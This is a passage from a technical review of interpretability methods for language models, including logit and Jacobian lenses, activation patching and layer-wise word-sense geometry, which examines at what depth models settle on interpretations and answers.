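A concept's absence from the lens's readings in the middle band is also inconclusive, because the model may still be using the concept. The researchers showed the model the same passage after two different questions. When they asked when the events took place, "past" appeared among the lens's top readings while the model read the passage. When they asked only for the next word, "past" never appeared, yet the model still chose a word in the right tense. The model evidently used the tense both times, but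 the question affected whether the tense took a form that the lens can show. The lens's most active vectors also account for only a small part of the hidden states, never more than 10% of the variance beyond what random vectors explain.

### A shared middle for languages, code and images

If the middle layers hold concepts and the last layers hold words, a model's middle-layer states should be similar for a Chinese sentence and its English translation. In one test of this, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, took 5,260 pairs of English and Chinese sentences, measured the cosine similarity between the last tokens' hidden states in each pair, and subtracted the average for mismatched pairs. Translations were clearly closer than mismatched sentences only in the middle layers. This held for two English-dominant Llama models, the Chinese-dominant Baichuan-2, and BLOOM,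 whose training data were more evenly mixed.

They then applied the logit lens to Llama 3 as it read Chinese text. At each position, they compared the score of the next Chinese token with the score of its English translation. Up to about layer 17 of 32, neither scored above chance. From there to layer 31, the English token scored higher, and the Chinese token passed it only at the very end. Baichuan-2 showed the reverse pattern, with English text going through a stage that looked more Chinese.

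BLOOM gives a good reason not to conclude that Llama thinks in English. Its middle layers, like Llama's, bring translations together, but the nearest tokens there were mostly symbols with no clear meaning. So a shared space can exist without being readable in any language. The English in Llama's readings may depend more on which tokens' unembedding vectors happen to lie near that space than on whether the model works in English.

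Wu and colleagues found the same tendency outside natural language. After a comma in a Python list, Llama 2's middle layers ranked "and" above the number or symbol that actually came next. Before the model wrote an argument to a function, its states were closer to the argument's role, such as "end", than to the expression it then wrote. In LLaVA, a model that accepts images, the nearest token to a patch of plain colour was the name of that colour more than 20% of the time at some middle layers. The evidence for images as a whole is weaker. The states for pictures and their captions were less alike than those for translations. In Chameleon, a second image model, patches matched the names of the objects they showed in only one layer, and that result was not statistically significant.

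The cosine comparison matters more for the question of depth because it does not involve the vocabulary and agrees with the paraphrase studies that found shared meaning easiest to read in the central layers. The logit lens also shows that the model switches late, from about layer 31, to the specific word in the specific language.

### When does the answer settle?

Two studies from May 2026 appear to disagree about when a model has an answer. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied the logit lens to nine models while the models reasoned through problems in writing. At the end of each reasoning step, they recorded the probability of the correct answer's token at every second layer. This probability was close to chance in early layers, rose through the middle layers, and often increased sharply near the final layer.

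Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, found the best layers much earlier. They gave Qwen3-4B simple tasks, such as deciding whether the sum of four numbers is even, with a template that put the verdict on the last line. At every position before the verdict, they computed how strongly the model already favoured one answer:

δ = log P(yes) − log P(no)

P(yes) is the probability that the model would write the "yes" verdict if it continued from that point. A ridge regression trained on each layer's hidden states predicted δ best at layers 20 to 23 of 36, with correlations between 0.886 and 0.902. The highest was at layer 22, a relative depth of roughly 0.6.

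Both results can be right, because a hidden state can contain a preference before that preference affects the logits computed from it by the unembedding. Suppose that at layer 21 a model represents a preference for "yes" over "no" with strength 3, along a direction that doesn't affect either token's logit. The logit lens gives each answer 50%, but a regression that has learned the direction recovers the 3, which corresponds to a 95% preference for "yes". If layer 34 then copies the preference into the direction that separates the two tokens in the unembedding, the logit lens's probability for "yes" jumps to 95%, even though the preference hasn't changed since layer 21.

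Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) give evidence of this in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*. They trained lenses much like the tuned lens on eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 models and tracked which directions each lens corrected most. These directions changed quickly from layer to layer, then slowly, then quickly again, in phases covering about 20%, 59% and 21% of the depth. In the 32-billion-parameter models, the trained lens gave the top rank to the token the model finally predicted at about 20% of positions after layer 1, while the logit lens almost never did so until the last phase. In that phase, large updates along a few directions bring the predicted token into line with the unembedding.

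Lombardo and colleagues take the early successes as a sign that the prediction is already present in a hidden form, and some of it may be. But the current token can still be identified very well from the state after layer 1, and a trained map can learn which tokens tend to follow it without using the rest of the text. The 20% probably includes many predictions that the map makes this way, which the model itself has not yet computed in any interesting sense.

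They also found that the last phase takes up a nearly constant number of layers, while the middle phase grows with the model's total number of layers. A late jump at 80% depth in a shallow model and one at 90% in a deep model may therefore be the same event, even though their relative depths differ.

The probability scale makes the late rise look even steeper. In a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens whose other logits are all 0, an answer with a logit of 8 has a probability of 3%. The probability is 18% at a logit of 10, 62% at 12, and 92% at 14. If the logit grew by the same amount at every layer, the probability would look flat for most of the network and then rise steeply.

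The two studies also have different targets. The logit lens measures how strongly a state favours the answer as the next token. Zhang and colleagues' regression predicts a verdict that may be dozens of tokens away. At those positions the last layers have to produce the next piece of the template, so it makes sense that the verdict is easier to read in earlier layers. Li and colleagues track the correct answer, while δ tracks whichever answer the model will give. On problems the model gets wrong, the probability of the correct answer may never rise, even if its own answer is already firmly settled.

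Both studies use "commitment" for a point in the generated text, not for a depth after which later layers change nothing. In Zhang and colleagues' main tasks, the preference became stable 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict, on average. The regression depends heavily on the prompt. When trained and tested on the same wording, it reached a correlation of about 0.95 at layer 21, but the correlation fell to 0.44 on a reworded prompt that was not in its training data. So layer 21 has no fixed "yes" direction, and a lens that uses a single map for all texts could easily miss the preference there.

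Li and colleagues checked their readings against a tuned lens, and the two agreed in at least 99.2% of cases on whether the answer's probability had passed a threshold. This doesn't rule out a large difference between the lenses, because agreement on a yes-or-no classification is easy to reach when most cases fall clearly on one side. It also doesn't show that the probability rises at the same layer under both lenses.

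### A failed replication on GPT-2

The Jacobian lens has not worked everywhere. In an independent test on GPT-2 Small, it ranked the model's own next token lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers compared. On GPT-2 Medium, it did better than the logit lens at 1 layer of 23, by a single rank. In the early layers of GPT-2 Small, its median rank for the right token was in the thousands, while the logit lens's was 43 or better.

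The Jacobian lens is meant to show what the model might say at some point, so predicting the next token is not quite the right test. In Sonnet 4.5, too, it rarely shows the next token before the last band. GPT-2 is also the model on which the logit lens works unusually well. However, the Jacobian lens also did worse at predicting each of the following five tokens, a test much closer to its purpose.

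The way the tester fitted the lens explains part of the failure. The first version used 30 text sequences, whereas the original used 1,000 prompts, but increasing the number to 150 made little difference. Leaving out the first 32 positions of each text improved the average rank in early layers from about 8,300 to about 400. Extreme values at the first positions can evidently distort an average Jacobian, as they do an average embedding. Even with this change, the logit lens still performed far better than the fitted lens. Other researchers reproduced several of the original findings on Qwen 3.6 27B with only 25 prompts, so the fitted lens may work better on larger models. Nobody has yet shown at what model size it starts to work, or why.

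A lens can get a good rank without reading anything from the hidden state, because common tokens are often right. In one GPT-2 test, the Jacobian lens won at 7 of 11 layers once the tester kept only the largest 1% of the entries in J_ℓ. But across 60 prompts it put only nine different tokens first, all of them filler such as commas and spaces. Comparisons of lenses should include a baseline that always guesses the most frequent tokens, and someone should look at which tokens each lens puts first.

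### Lenses that disagree about the same state

Given "The capital of France is", the 32-layer model Phi-2 predicts "Paris" with a leading space, which is a different token from "Paris" without one. A recent lens decodes a hidden state by running it through the remaining layers with attention to other tokens switched off. With this lens, the version without the space ranks first at around layers 20 to 25, and the version with the space ranks first after that. This could mean that the model represents the city before it selects the exact token. The earlier stage doesn't appear with the logit lens or with Patchscopes, which inserts the hidden state into a different prompt and reads off what the model writes next.

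This lens switches off attention to other tokens, which also departs from what the model does, and a prediction may well depend on information that attention would have brought in later. Its developers therefore go too far when they argue that it shows the true meaning of a hidden state because it follows from the model's own structure and needs no training data. Each lens handles the rest of the network differently. The logit lens skips it, the tuned lens replaces it with the best guess at the outcome, and the Jacobian lens replaces it with an average effect. Because the lenses measure different things, two of them can give different readings of the same state even when both work correctly.

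Lenses agree near the end of the network because fewer layers remain to be replaced as ℓ approaches L, and all these formulas turn into the unembedding. They would agree there whatever the model was doing, so their agreement is little evidence that they are accurate. The choice of lens matters most in the early and middle layers, but more readings won't settle which lens to believe there. To find out, researchers have to change the hidden state and see whether the model's answer changes with it.

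## At what depth does changing the model's state change its interpretation or answer?

Researchers get another curve over depth when they change a hidden state at each layer in turn and measure the effect on the output. The architecture alone often determines both ends of that curve, so any model would show some of the apparent evidence for late commitment.

### Activation patching, step by step

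Activation patching needs two texts that lead to different outputs. If we extend both the flooded-river and vanished-money texts with ", which was", a likely next word is "muddy" after the first and "closed" after the second.

1. Run the model on the money text (the donor) and save its hidden states.
2. Run it on the river text (the base) and record the logit difference LD = logit("closed") − logit("muddy").
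3. Run the river text again, but replace the hidden state at one position after layer ℓ with the donor's state from the same place. The later layers then compute as usual.
4. Record the new LD and work out how far it has moved from the base towards the donor:

R = (LD_patched − LD_base) / (LD_donor − LD_base)

5. Repeat for other layers and positions.

If LD is −2 for the base, 4 for the donor and 1 after the patch, then R = 3/6 = 0.5. *Test, then Route* (2026) uses this measure and also reports how often the answer flips. It counts a flip only if the two candidate answers together keep at least 30% of the probability, which is meant to exclude patches that merely break the model.

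Flip counts can make a gradual change look sudden. If R rose evenly from 0 to 1 over 30 layers in this example, the preferred word would switch in one step at layer 10, where LD crosses zero. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) gives a similar warning about probabilities and recommends including a measure that is roughly linear in the logits.

*Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) uses two controls to test whether the donor's information causes the effect. The first replaces a state with itself, which should change nothing. The second makes a random change of equal size to test whether any disturbance that large would have the same effect.

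Copying the donor's state into the base run tests whether that state is sufficient to produce the donor's answer, while copying the base's state into the donor run tests whether the donor's state is necessary. If the states at "bank" and at the comma after it both carry the word's sense, each could be sufficient without being necessary.

### What a patch must do in any model

At the final position, here "was", a patch after the last layer gives the unembedding exactly the donor's vector, so the output has to be the donor's. This would happen even in an untrained model with random weights. Other positions have fixed values of R as well:

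| Patched position | R before layer 1 | R after the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| All the words that differ between the texts | 1 | 0 |
| "bank" | 0 | 0 |
| "was" | 0 | 1 |

Before layer 1, patching all the differing words turns the base text into the donor text, and "bank" and "was" have the same vectors in both. After the last layer, the next-word prediction uses only the vector at "was".

Any successful patch at "bank" is therefore a real finding. At "was", the informative result is the earliest depth at which the patch works, and at the differing words it is the depth at which the patch stops working. For example, *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models* (Haim and McNamee, 2026) found that in calendar problems, edits to input tokens work in roughly the first two thirds of the layers and edits to the last token work in the last third.

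A failed patch at the last position does not show that the model's answer is still undetermined. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) gave models an instruction to avoid a word, then replaced the last position's state with one from a run without the instruction. In layers 0 to 17 of 28, this changed the word's probability by less than 0.01, because later layers could still read the instruction from other positions.

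A patch can also succeed well before the model has computed its answer. Suppose the state at "was" holds only the information that the bank is a business. Later layers could compute "closed" from that, so the patch would succeed before any layer had computed the word. The earliest successful patch therefore shows only when the decisive information has arrived.

In some architectures, patches on input words also stop working early, whatever the text means. In Gemma-4-E4B-it, the last 18 of 42 layers reuse attention information computed by earlier layers. From layer 23 onwards, at about 55% depth, no later computation reads the states at non-final positions, so patching them cannot affect the output.

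The method used to locate the change can create a false boundary. *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?* (2025) fits each curve of flip rates with two flat segments and calls the break between them the onset layer. If the true curve is a straight line, the fit still returns a break near the middle.

These problems apply to a claimed threshold at 62% to 71% depth. *We Can Predict Which Layer Will Matter Most* (2026) swapped hidden states in GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. Swaps below the threshold had almost no effect, while swaps at or above it flipped the output. The paper interprets this as "causal commitment". But swaps at the position being read must start to work at some depth in any model. The controls (random vectors, self-replacement and shuffled positions) do not rule out this explanation, because none of them puts the donor's final state at that position.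 The threshold is therefore poor evidence that models commit suddenly to an answer.

### When later text no longer needs a written answer

Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, used patches at an earlier position to study how a model's written answer affects its next one. The study covered 22 models and 120 entities, with six yes-or-no questions about each, such as "Is chess a sport?" and "Is chess a game?". Armstrong inserted "Yes" or "No" as the model's answer to one question and measured the effect on its answer to another:

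κ = log-odds of "Yes" after a first "Yes" − log-odds of "Yes" after a first "No"

The effect often ran opposite to the first answer. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, κ was positive for only 19% of question pairs. The paper calls the effect self-commitment, which is separate from whether later layers still change an interpretation or answer.

The two conversations differ in only one token, so any difference in the model's computation starts there. Armstrong took the difference between the hidden states for "Yes" and "No" at that token and added it to the "No" conversation at one layer. Adding it at the input embedding reproduced between 99.6% and 101.1% of κ. This checks the code, because the result at that layer has to be close to 100%.

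The depth at which the patch stopped working differed by model family. In the Qwen models, the patch reproduced nearly the full effect until 35% to 65% depth and then weakened sharply. In the Llama, Gemma and Mistral models, the decline began at 15% to 30% depth and was gradual. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the patch still reproduced at least 90% of the effect at layer 4 of 32, but no more than 10% by layer 20. The corresponding layers in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct were 15 and 27 of 28.

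By the end of that range, the relevant information from the answer token has already reached later positions, so changing the token's state there is too late to affect the output. The measurements used only 13 layers per model, so the exact boundaries are uncertain, but the difference between model families is much larger than that uncertainty. A depth measured in Llama is therefore a poor estimate for Qwen, even for the same questions.

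### A blend of two countries

The clearest test of when a model settles on an interpretation of a word comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a word that was partly one country and partly another, and tracked how its hidden state changed with depth. They used 16 pairs of country names and 40 sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In place of the country's input embedding, they inserted a mixture of the embeddings e_A and e_B:

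x(α) = (1 − α) e_B + α e_A

They increased α from 0, which is purely country B, to 1, which is purely country A. At every sampled layer, they measured how far the hidden state had moved along the line from the pure-B state to the pure-A state:

s_ℓ(α) = (h_ℓ(α) − h_ℓ(0)) · (h_ℓ(1) − h_ℓ(0)) / ‖h_ℓ(1) − h_ℓ(0)‖²

This share is 0 for pure B and 1 for pure A at every layer. If the hidden state followed the mixture, a mixture with 30% of country A would have a share of about 0.3, which is roughly what happened in the early layers. From about 38% depth, the share stayed near 0 or 1 and jumped between them at some value of α. The jump was similarly sharp in all later layers.

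The jump was sudden as α increased, but it emerged more gradually with depth. The researchers measured the jump's width, which is how much α had to increase to move the share from 0.1 to 0.9. The width would be 0.8 if the state followed the mixture exactly and 0 if the jump were instantaneous. It fell steeply between about 21% and 42% depth, so the jump developed over about a fifth of the network.

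The most ambiguous mixtures took longer to resolve. For each pair of countries, the researchers chose the α that favoured neither country on average and looked at the individual sentences. In early layers, most shares were near 0.5. About halfway through the network, shares in the part of the state that the Jacobian lens reads were mostly near one country or the other, but many shares in the rest of the state were still near 0.5. Shares in both parts had moved toward one country or the other by the middle of the band that runs from 38% to 92% depth, so 38% is too early an estimate of where the whole hidden state resolves these mixtures.

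The experiment provides good evidence that the middle layers turn a graded input into a choice between two concepts, but weaker evidence that the model commits to an interpretation. The jump could stay equally sharp even if individual sentences switched from one country to the other in later layers, so a test of commitment would need to follow each sentence through those layers. The experiment also changed the input and measured the hidden state rather than the model's answer.

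Ordinary ambiguity may also be resolved at other depths. Real text never contains a word embedding halfway between those of "France" and "China". The word "bank" has one embedding but two established senses, and a model might keep both available through more layers.

### Deleting and reordering layers

An earlier study, *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2024), deleted one layer or swapped two neighbouring layers without retraining the model. The models still made the same top prediction 72% to 95% of the time, except when the change was at either end of the network. Swapping middle layers did less harm than deleting one. Changing the first layer was catastrophic in every model, and swapping the last two was similarly harmful in some models but not in GPT-2. Belrose and colleagues had previously found that only the first layer was crucial.

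Lad and colleagues combined these results with probes, lenses and measurements of individual neurons to propose four stages:

| Stage | Proposed function | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combine neighbouring tokens into words and names | Attention to nearby tokens; great sensitivity to deletion |
| Feature engineering | Build up features of meaning from context | Word-sense probes improve and peak around the middle |
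| Prediction ensembling | Turn those features into candidate next tokens | From about the middle, more neurons raise the scores of particular tokens |
| Residual sharpening | Suppress unsuitable candidates | In roughly the last 10% of layers, neurons that lower scores become more important |

The word-sense probes peaked at depths where the logit lens still gave very uncertain predictions. Lad and colleagues concluded that meaning is present in the middle layers but "not yet used for prediction". The lens result supports only the narrower claim that the unembedding cannot yet turn that meaning into a confident prediction. Later layers or positions may already be using it.

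Deletion also can't show that a middle layer is unimportant for interpretation. Lad and colleagues tested a million tokens of general text, in which many next tokens are easy to predict. Deleting a layer needed only for an occasional ambiguous word could have little effect on the average. Their results are better evidence that most predictions do not depend on any single middle layer. This fits the patching and country experiments, where the changes were gradual and no single layer accounted for all of them.

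### Wrong in the middle, right at the end

Even a clear preference in the middle layers may not last. In *Wrong Before Right*, Deng (2026) studied 17 models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and found that middle layers often favour the wrong answer before later layers correct it. The main test used 278 pairs of contexts that differ only in a word or phrase that reverses the answer, such as a negation.

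Deng compared the two contexts at each layer through the logit lens. Take an invented pair, "The brakes work" and "The brakes do not work", with "safe" and "unsafe" as the candidate answers. Let m be logit("safe") − logit("unsafe"). The score is

DiD_ℓ = m_ℓ(first context) − m_ℓ(second context)

Subtracting removes any general preference for the word "safe". If m is 1.0 without "not" and 1.6 with it at some middle layer, DiD is −0.6, so the negation has shifted m in the wrong direction. If the values at the last layer are 3.0 and −2.0, DiD is 5.0 and the model distinguishes the contexts correctly.

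Deng's commitment depth is the last depth at which DiD has the opposite sign from the final output. Beyond it, the favoured answer stays the same, though its probability may keep changing. Commitment depth was 55% to 59% for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models and 34% for the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B. For pairs that tested who did what to whom, it ranged from 53% to 64% across three models.

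The logit lens can exaggerate the wrong phase, so Deng also copied middle-layer states into a neutral context and recorded which answer the model produced. The model often gave the wrong answer there too. The check mattered most for Llama, whose wrong-answer score was 0.72 with the logit lens but only 0.023 with the transplanted states. The transplants are good evidence that some states carry a preference for the wrong answer that the model can use. They don't show that the model would have given the wrong answer in the original context, where later layers receive other information.

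Deng next weakened everything that the last 15% of layers add to the residual stream. Removing those additions completely lowered a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on negation only from 98% to 95%. Of the pairs with the largest wrong-answer scores, 11% flipped, compared with none of those with the smallest. For pairs about who did what to whom, the rates were 29.3% and 3.4%.

Much of this evidence for late correction repeats the logit-lens result. If the last 15% of layers add nothing, the unembedding reads the state from 85% depth, exactly as the logit lens does there. Any pair that flips must therefore have had the wrong sign at that depth, and the wrong-answer score already includes it. The small drop in accuracy is more informative because it shows that nearly all the negation pairs were already right by 85% depth, so the correction usually happens before the last 15% of layers.

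Changes in later layers can also make an answer worse. *MLLMs Get It Right, Then Get It Wrong* (2026) studied models that process both images and text. In 85% of cases where the two conflicted and a model answered wrongly, its prediction had moved from the image towards the text. Abrupt changes occurred at similar depths when there was no conflict, so a late change does not by itself show whether the model is correcting an error or making one.

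### Is there a single commitment depth?

The depth of commitment can vary between inputs. An average depth of 57% could come from inputs that all settle near 57%, or from a mixture of some that settle at 30% and others at 80%. The distribution matters more than the average for stopping the computation early or removing layers.

Training can also change the commitment depth without changing the answers. Deng fine-tuned a small Qwen2.5 model in two ways, and both versions answered all the held-out test items correctly. The version trained only on the right outputs committed to its answer at 46% depth on average. The other version, which was also penalized when its middle layers favored the wrong answer, committed at 23%. The penalty used the same lens as the measurement, which by itself would lower the second figure, but the transplant test confirmed that the preference for the wrong answer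 had become much weaker.

So no single depth applies to every input, task or model. The experiments in this section also measure different events:

| Study | Models | What the depth marks | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Verbalizable Representations* | Sonnet 4.5 | A blended word's state starts to favour one country sharply | About 0.38 |
| Armstrong | Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 | Changing a written answer starts to lose its effect on the next one | 0.35 to 0.65 |
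| Armstrong | Llama, Gemma, Mistral | Same | 0.15 to 0.30 |
| *Semantic Gravity Wells* | One 28-layer model | Last-token patches start to change the answer | About 0.64 |
| Deng | Qwen2.5 32B | The favoured answer to a negation pair stops reversing | 0.55 to 0.59 |
| Deng | Two Qwen2.5 models, Llama 3 8B | The favoured answer about who did what to whom stops reversing | 0.53 to 0.64 |

### Interpretation before answer

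The table suggests that models interpret their input before they compute an answer, but comparisons across models and tasks are weak evidence for that order. A better test changes an interpretation and an answer in the same model on the same prompts. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports such a test on prompts like "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Replacing the direction for "spider" in Sonnet 4.5's hidden states with the direction for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, these replacements produced the intended answer 70% of the time.

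The researchers then compared this with replacing the answer directly. Changing the intermediate concept took effect a median of about 17 percent earlier in the network. If the "spider" direction had worked only because it already contained some of "8", both changes should have taken effect at the same depth. The model evidently used its interpretation of the description to compute the answer in later layers.

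A longer calculation shows the same order. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 in Opus 4.5, 21 became the top lens reading at around 71% depth, 42 about eight percentage points later, and 49 only in the final layers. Activation patching confirmed that the intermediate values affected the calculation at these same depths. Even an intermediate result can therefore appear well after 38% depth, and the depth of an interpretation depends on how much computation it requires.

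A concept can also have one role in the interpretation and another in the answer. In another experiment, the model read a sentence that implied a country, for example by mentioning croissants and the Louvre, and had to name either that country or a different one. Removing the "France" direction at 38% to 54% depth barely affected the model's ability to name France, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when told to name another country. Removing it at 75% to 92% depth made the model less likely to say "France" under either instruction. The model was using the concept in the earlier layers to work out which country to avoid and in the later layers to produce the word.

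## Why do late embeddings of different meanings look alike while predictions differ?

In Qwen2.5-32B, the hidden states for two senses of a word such as "bank" are furthest apart in the middle layers and move closer together near the end. Even then, the model can predict very different next words for the two senses. Scott and colleagues found this pattern in three models and concluded that late layers keep the distinction in a form that cosine similarity largely fails to capture. Simple geometry shows this is possible, but some of their evidence is weaker than it looks.

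### Distance and prediction at every layer

The study began with 190 homonyms, such as "bank", and 97 words with a newer sense that grew out of an older one, such as "mouse". Claude Sonnet 4.5 drafted sentences for each sense, and the researchers edited them. They measured the cosine distance between the ambiguous word's hidden states in the two senses, and used the logit lens to compute the KL divergence between the next-token predictions at that word. In a second set of sentence pairs, with the word at the same position in both sentences, they patched the word's hidden state from one sentence into the other and counted how many of the ten most likely next tokens then matched those of the donor sentence.

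These are the results for homonyms, with each model's layers split into three groups:

| Model | Measure | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Cosine distance (mean) | 0.069 | 0.215 | 0.167 |
| | Prediction divergence (nats) | 2.1 | 10.7 | 16.5 |
| | Top ten shared with donor | 34% | 79% | 97% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Cosine distance (median) | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| | Prediction divergence (rank) | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.82 |
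| | Top ten shared with donor | 28% | 73% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Cosine distance (median) | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| | Prediction divergence (rank) | 0.14 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| | Top ten shared with donor | 23% | 66% | 95% |

KL divergence is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. Some of Llama's divergences were infinite, so for Llama and Qwen the paper gives ranks scaled from 0 to 1. These ranks show that divergence rises, but not by how much. Words with a newer sense behaved almost the same as homonyms.

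### What the measurements support

Scott and colleagues' own measurements contradict their summary that predictions differ most exactly where the hidden states are closest. In GPT-2 and Qwen, the states are closest in the early layers, and in Llama the early and late medians are equal. In Qwen, the distance also rises again at the last layer to 0.50, which is not significantly different from the 0.53 at the other layers. The unembedding uses only that last state, so Qwen's differing predictions do not come from unusually similar states.

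The paper also has no baseline for how far apart unrelated words are. Timkey and van Schijndel found an average distance of about 0.12 between random tokens in GPT-2's last layer. The two set-ups differ, but compared with that figure, a late distance of 0.17 between two senses of one word is not obviously small. Scott and colleagues reply that the vectors of decoder models crowd together most in the middle layers, so correcting for this would only raise the mid-depth peak. That may hold for Llama and Qwen, but GPT-2's vectors crowd together most at the end.

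The rise in prediction divergence may be partly an artefact of missing normalization. The paper describes multiplying each hidden state directly by the unembedding and doesn't mention the normalization that the real model applies first. Hidden states get longer with depth, and without normalization a longer state gives proportionally larger logits. Suppose one token leads another by 3 logits in one sentence and trails it by 3 in the other. The divergence is then 2.7 nats. If both states become ten times longer without changing direction, the lead becomes 30 logits and the divergence 30 nats. A mean of 16.5 nats is suspiciously high, because it means a token likely in one sentence typically has about a fourteen-millionth of that probability in the other. The infinite values in Llama also came from almost certain predictions, even though the word after "bank" is rarely that predictable. The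 published code should show whether the researchers left the normalization out.

They also selected sentence pairs in a way that guaranteed some of the result. They kept a pair for the lens experiment only if the predictions diverged by more than 0.5, and for the patching experiment only if they diverged by more than 1 and shared fewer than four of the top ten tokens. Since the last hidden state determines the prediction, the last states in these pairs had to differ. A patch at the very end of the network succeeds in any model, so the 95% overlap in late layers is almost no additional evidence. The 66% to 79% overlap in the middle layers is more informative, because later layers could still draw on the original sentence, yet they mostly kept the donor's prediction.

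Three of the about 160 pairs make it unclear where the researchers checked the predictions. "They have a cast for acting" and "They have a cast for healing" passed the check for all three models, but the text up to "cast" is identical, so a decoder's states and predictions at that word must be identical too. The same is true of a pair with "pen" and, for two of the models, one with "crane". Either the check used a later position for these pairs, or something went wrong. The three pairs hardly affect the averages, but they illustrate a warning in *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (Marques, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) that a low separation score in a decoder means little unless the researcher controls for the word's position in the sentence.

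In a third experiment, Scott and colleagues set the states of one layer at a time to zero and measured how much of the difference between senses survived in later layers. In GPT-2 and Qwen, zeroing an early layer removed nearly all of the distance between senses. In Llama, zeroing an early layer removed 8% of the distance, and zeroing a middle layer removed 14%. Llama's divergence between predictions, however, fell by at least 95% whichever layer was zeroed. The researchers could not find an architectural reason for the contrast. Llama's percentages for predictions are also hard to interpret because some of the original divergences were infinite.

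Two findings hold despite these objections. The distance between senses falls from the middle layers to the late ones in all three models, and the hidden state in the middle layers already determines most of the next prediction.

### Nearly parallel states, opposite predictions

No experiment is needed to show that similar states can give different predictions. Take the flooded-river and vanished-money texts, both ending in "which was", and suppose that a model's normalized final states are (10, 1) for the river and (10, −1) for the money. Their cosine is

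(10 × 10 − 1 × 1) / 101 = 0.98

Let the vocabulary have two tokens, with the unembedding row (0, 3) for "muddy" and (0, −3) for "closed". The river state gives logits of 3 and −3, so the probability of "muddy" is

e³ / (e³ + e⁻³) = 0.9975

The money state gives "closed" the same probability. The KL divergence between the two predictions is 0.9975 × 6 − 0.0025 × 6, or about 6 nats.

The first coordinate makes up 99% of each state's squared length and so dominates the cosine, but it has no effect on the choice of token. In general, the log-odds between tokens a and b depend only on the difference between their rows w_a and w_b:

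log(p_a / p_b) = (w_a − w_b) · norm(h)

Any part of the state that adds equally to both logits has no effect on the prediction. Very different states can therefore also produce the same prediction. For example, if the first coordinate adds equally to both logits, the states (10, 1) and (−10, 1) give identical predictions despite having a cosine of −0.98.

Centering would expose the difference in the example. Subtracting the mean, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine of −1. Centering may help less with real embeddings, because two states at the word "bank" probably also share a component that comes from the word itself.

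Adding a third coordinate that the unembedding ignores reproduces the whole pattern. If the middle-layer states are (8, 0, 6) and (8, 0, −6), their cosine is 0.28, and the logit lens gives "muddy" and "closed" 50% each in both texts. If later layers turn these states into (10, 1, 0) and (10, −1, 0), the cosine distance drops from 0.72 to 0.02 while the divergence between predictions rises from 0 to about 6 nats. The sense has moved from a large component that the unembedding ignores to a small one that it uses. When they trained lenses on other Qwen models, Lombardo and colleagues found signs of such a late move into the unembedding's directions.

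Scott and colleagues also measured the cosine distance between the two lists of logits, which partly tests this explanation. In GPT-2, the logit distance kept rising to the end while the distance between the states fell, as expected from the example. In the other two models, the logit distance also fell late, from 0.65 to 0.55 in Llama and from 0.71 to 0.61 in Qwen.

The late fall in Llama and Qwen doesn't refute the explanation, because a cosine over logits weights every token equally, while softmax depends mostly on the few highest logits. Suppose 100,000 tokens each have a logit of 2 or −2 that is the same in both sentences, and two other tokens have logits of 20 and 10 in one sentence and 10 and 20 in the other. The cosine between the two lists of logits is above 0.999, yet the model gives a different token a probability above 99% after each sentence. A better test would measure the distance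 between states only along the directions that separate the likely next tokens.

### A control for sense

Two sentences that use "bank" in the same sense also differ in their hidden states and predictions. To attribute a difference to sense, a study has to compare different-sense pairs with same-sense pairs. Scott and colleagues came close to this with their word-order control, but they measured only distances, not predictions.

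Ma, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Layer-wise Representations of English and Chinese Homonymy in Pre-trained Language Models*, included the same-sense comparison. They used 100 English homonyms with ten sentences for each sense and measured angles, because cosine compresses small ones. A fall in cosine from 1 to 0.98 is a turn of about 11 degrees, while a fall from 0.02 to 0 is a turn of about 1 degree. Their score for each layer is

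D = (S_same − B_same) − (S_diff − B_diff)

Similarity is 90 degrees minus the angle between two embeddings. S_same is the average similarity between uses of a word in the same sense, and S_diff is the average between uses in different senses. The two B terms are the similarities of randomly chosen words from the same sentences. D is therefore the number of degrees by which sharing a sense brings two uses closer.

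In three Llama 3 models, D peaked at 19% to 25% of the depth, with a maximum of about 17 degrees, and then declined, apart from a small second peak. In three Qwen2.5 models, it peaked at 29% to 39% of the depth and then declined. The late fall in these two families therefore does involve sense. In GPT-2 Small, D peaked at 75% of the depth, and in the two largest GPT-2 models it peaked at the last layer, so not all decoders show a late fall.

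Grammar accounts for part of D. The score was nearly always higher when a homonym's two senses were different parts of speech, and in English this advantage was usually clearest at layers before the overall peak. Scott and colleagues' material includes many such homonyms, such as "saw" in "I saw him yesterday" and "The saw cuts wood easily". A model would predict different words after each "saw" from grammar alone, so some of the divergence in their results has little to do with word meaning.

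### When angles begin to track predictions

A falling average distance doesn't mean that late cosines have stopped tracking predictions. For that, one has to ask whether, within a single layer, the pairs of states that are further apart also lead to more different predictions. Three invented pairs show how the two questions come apart:

| Pair | Divergence of final predictions | Distance, middle layer | Distance, late layer |
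|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| B | 2 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| C | 3 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

The average distance falls from 0.62 to 0.40, but the Spearman correlation with divergence rises from −0.5 to 1.

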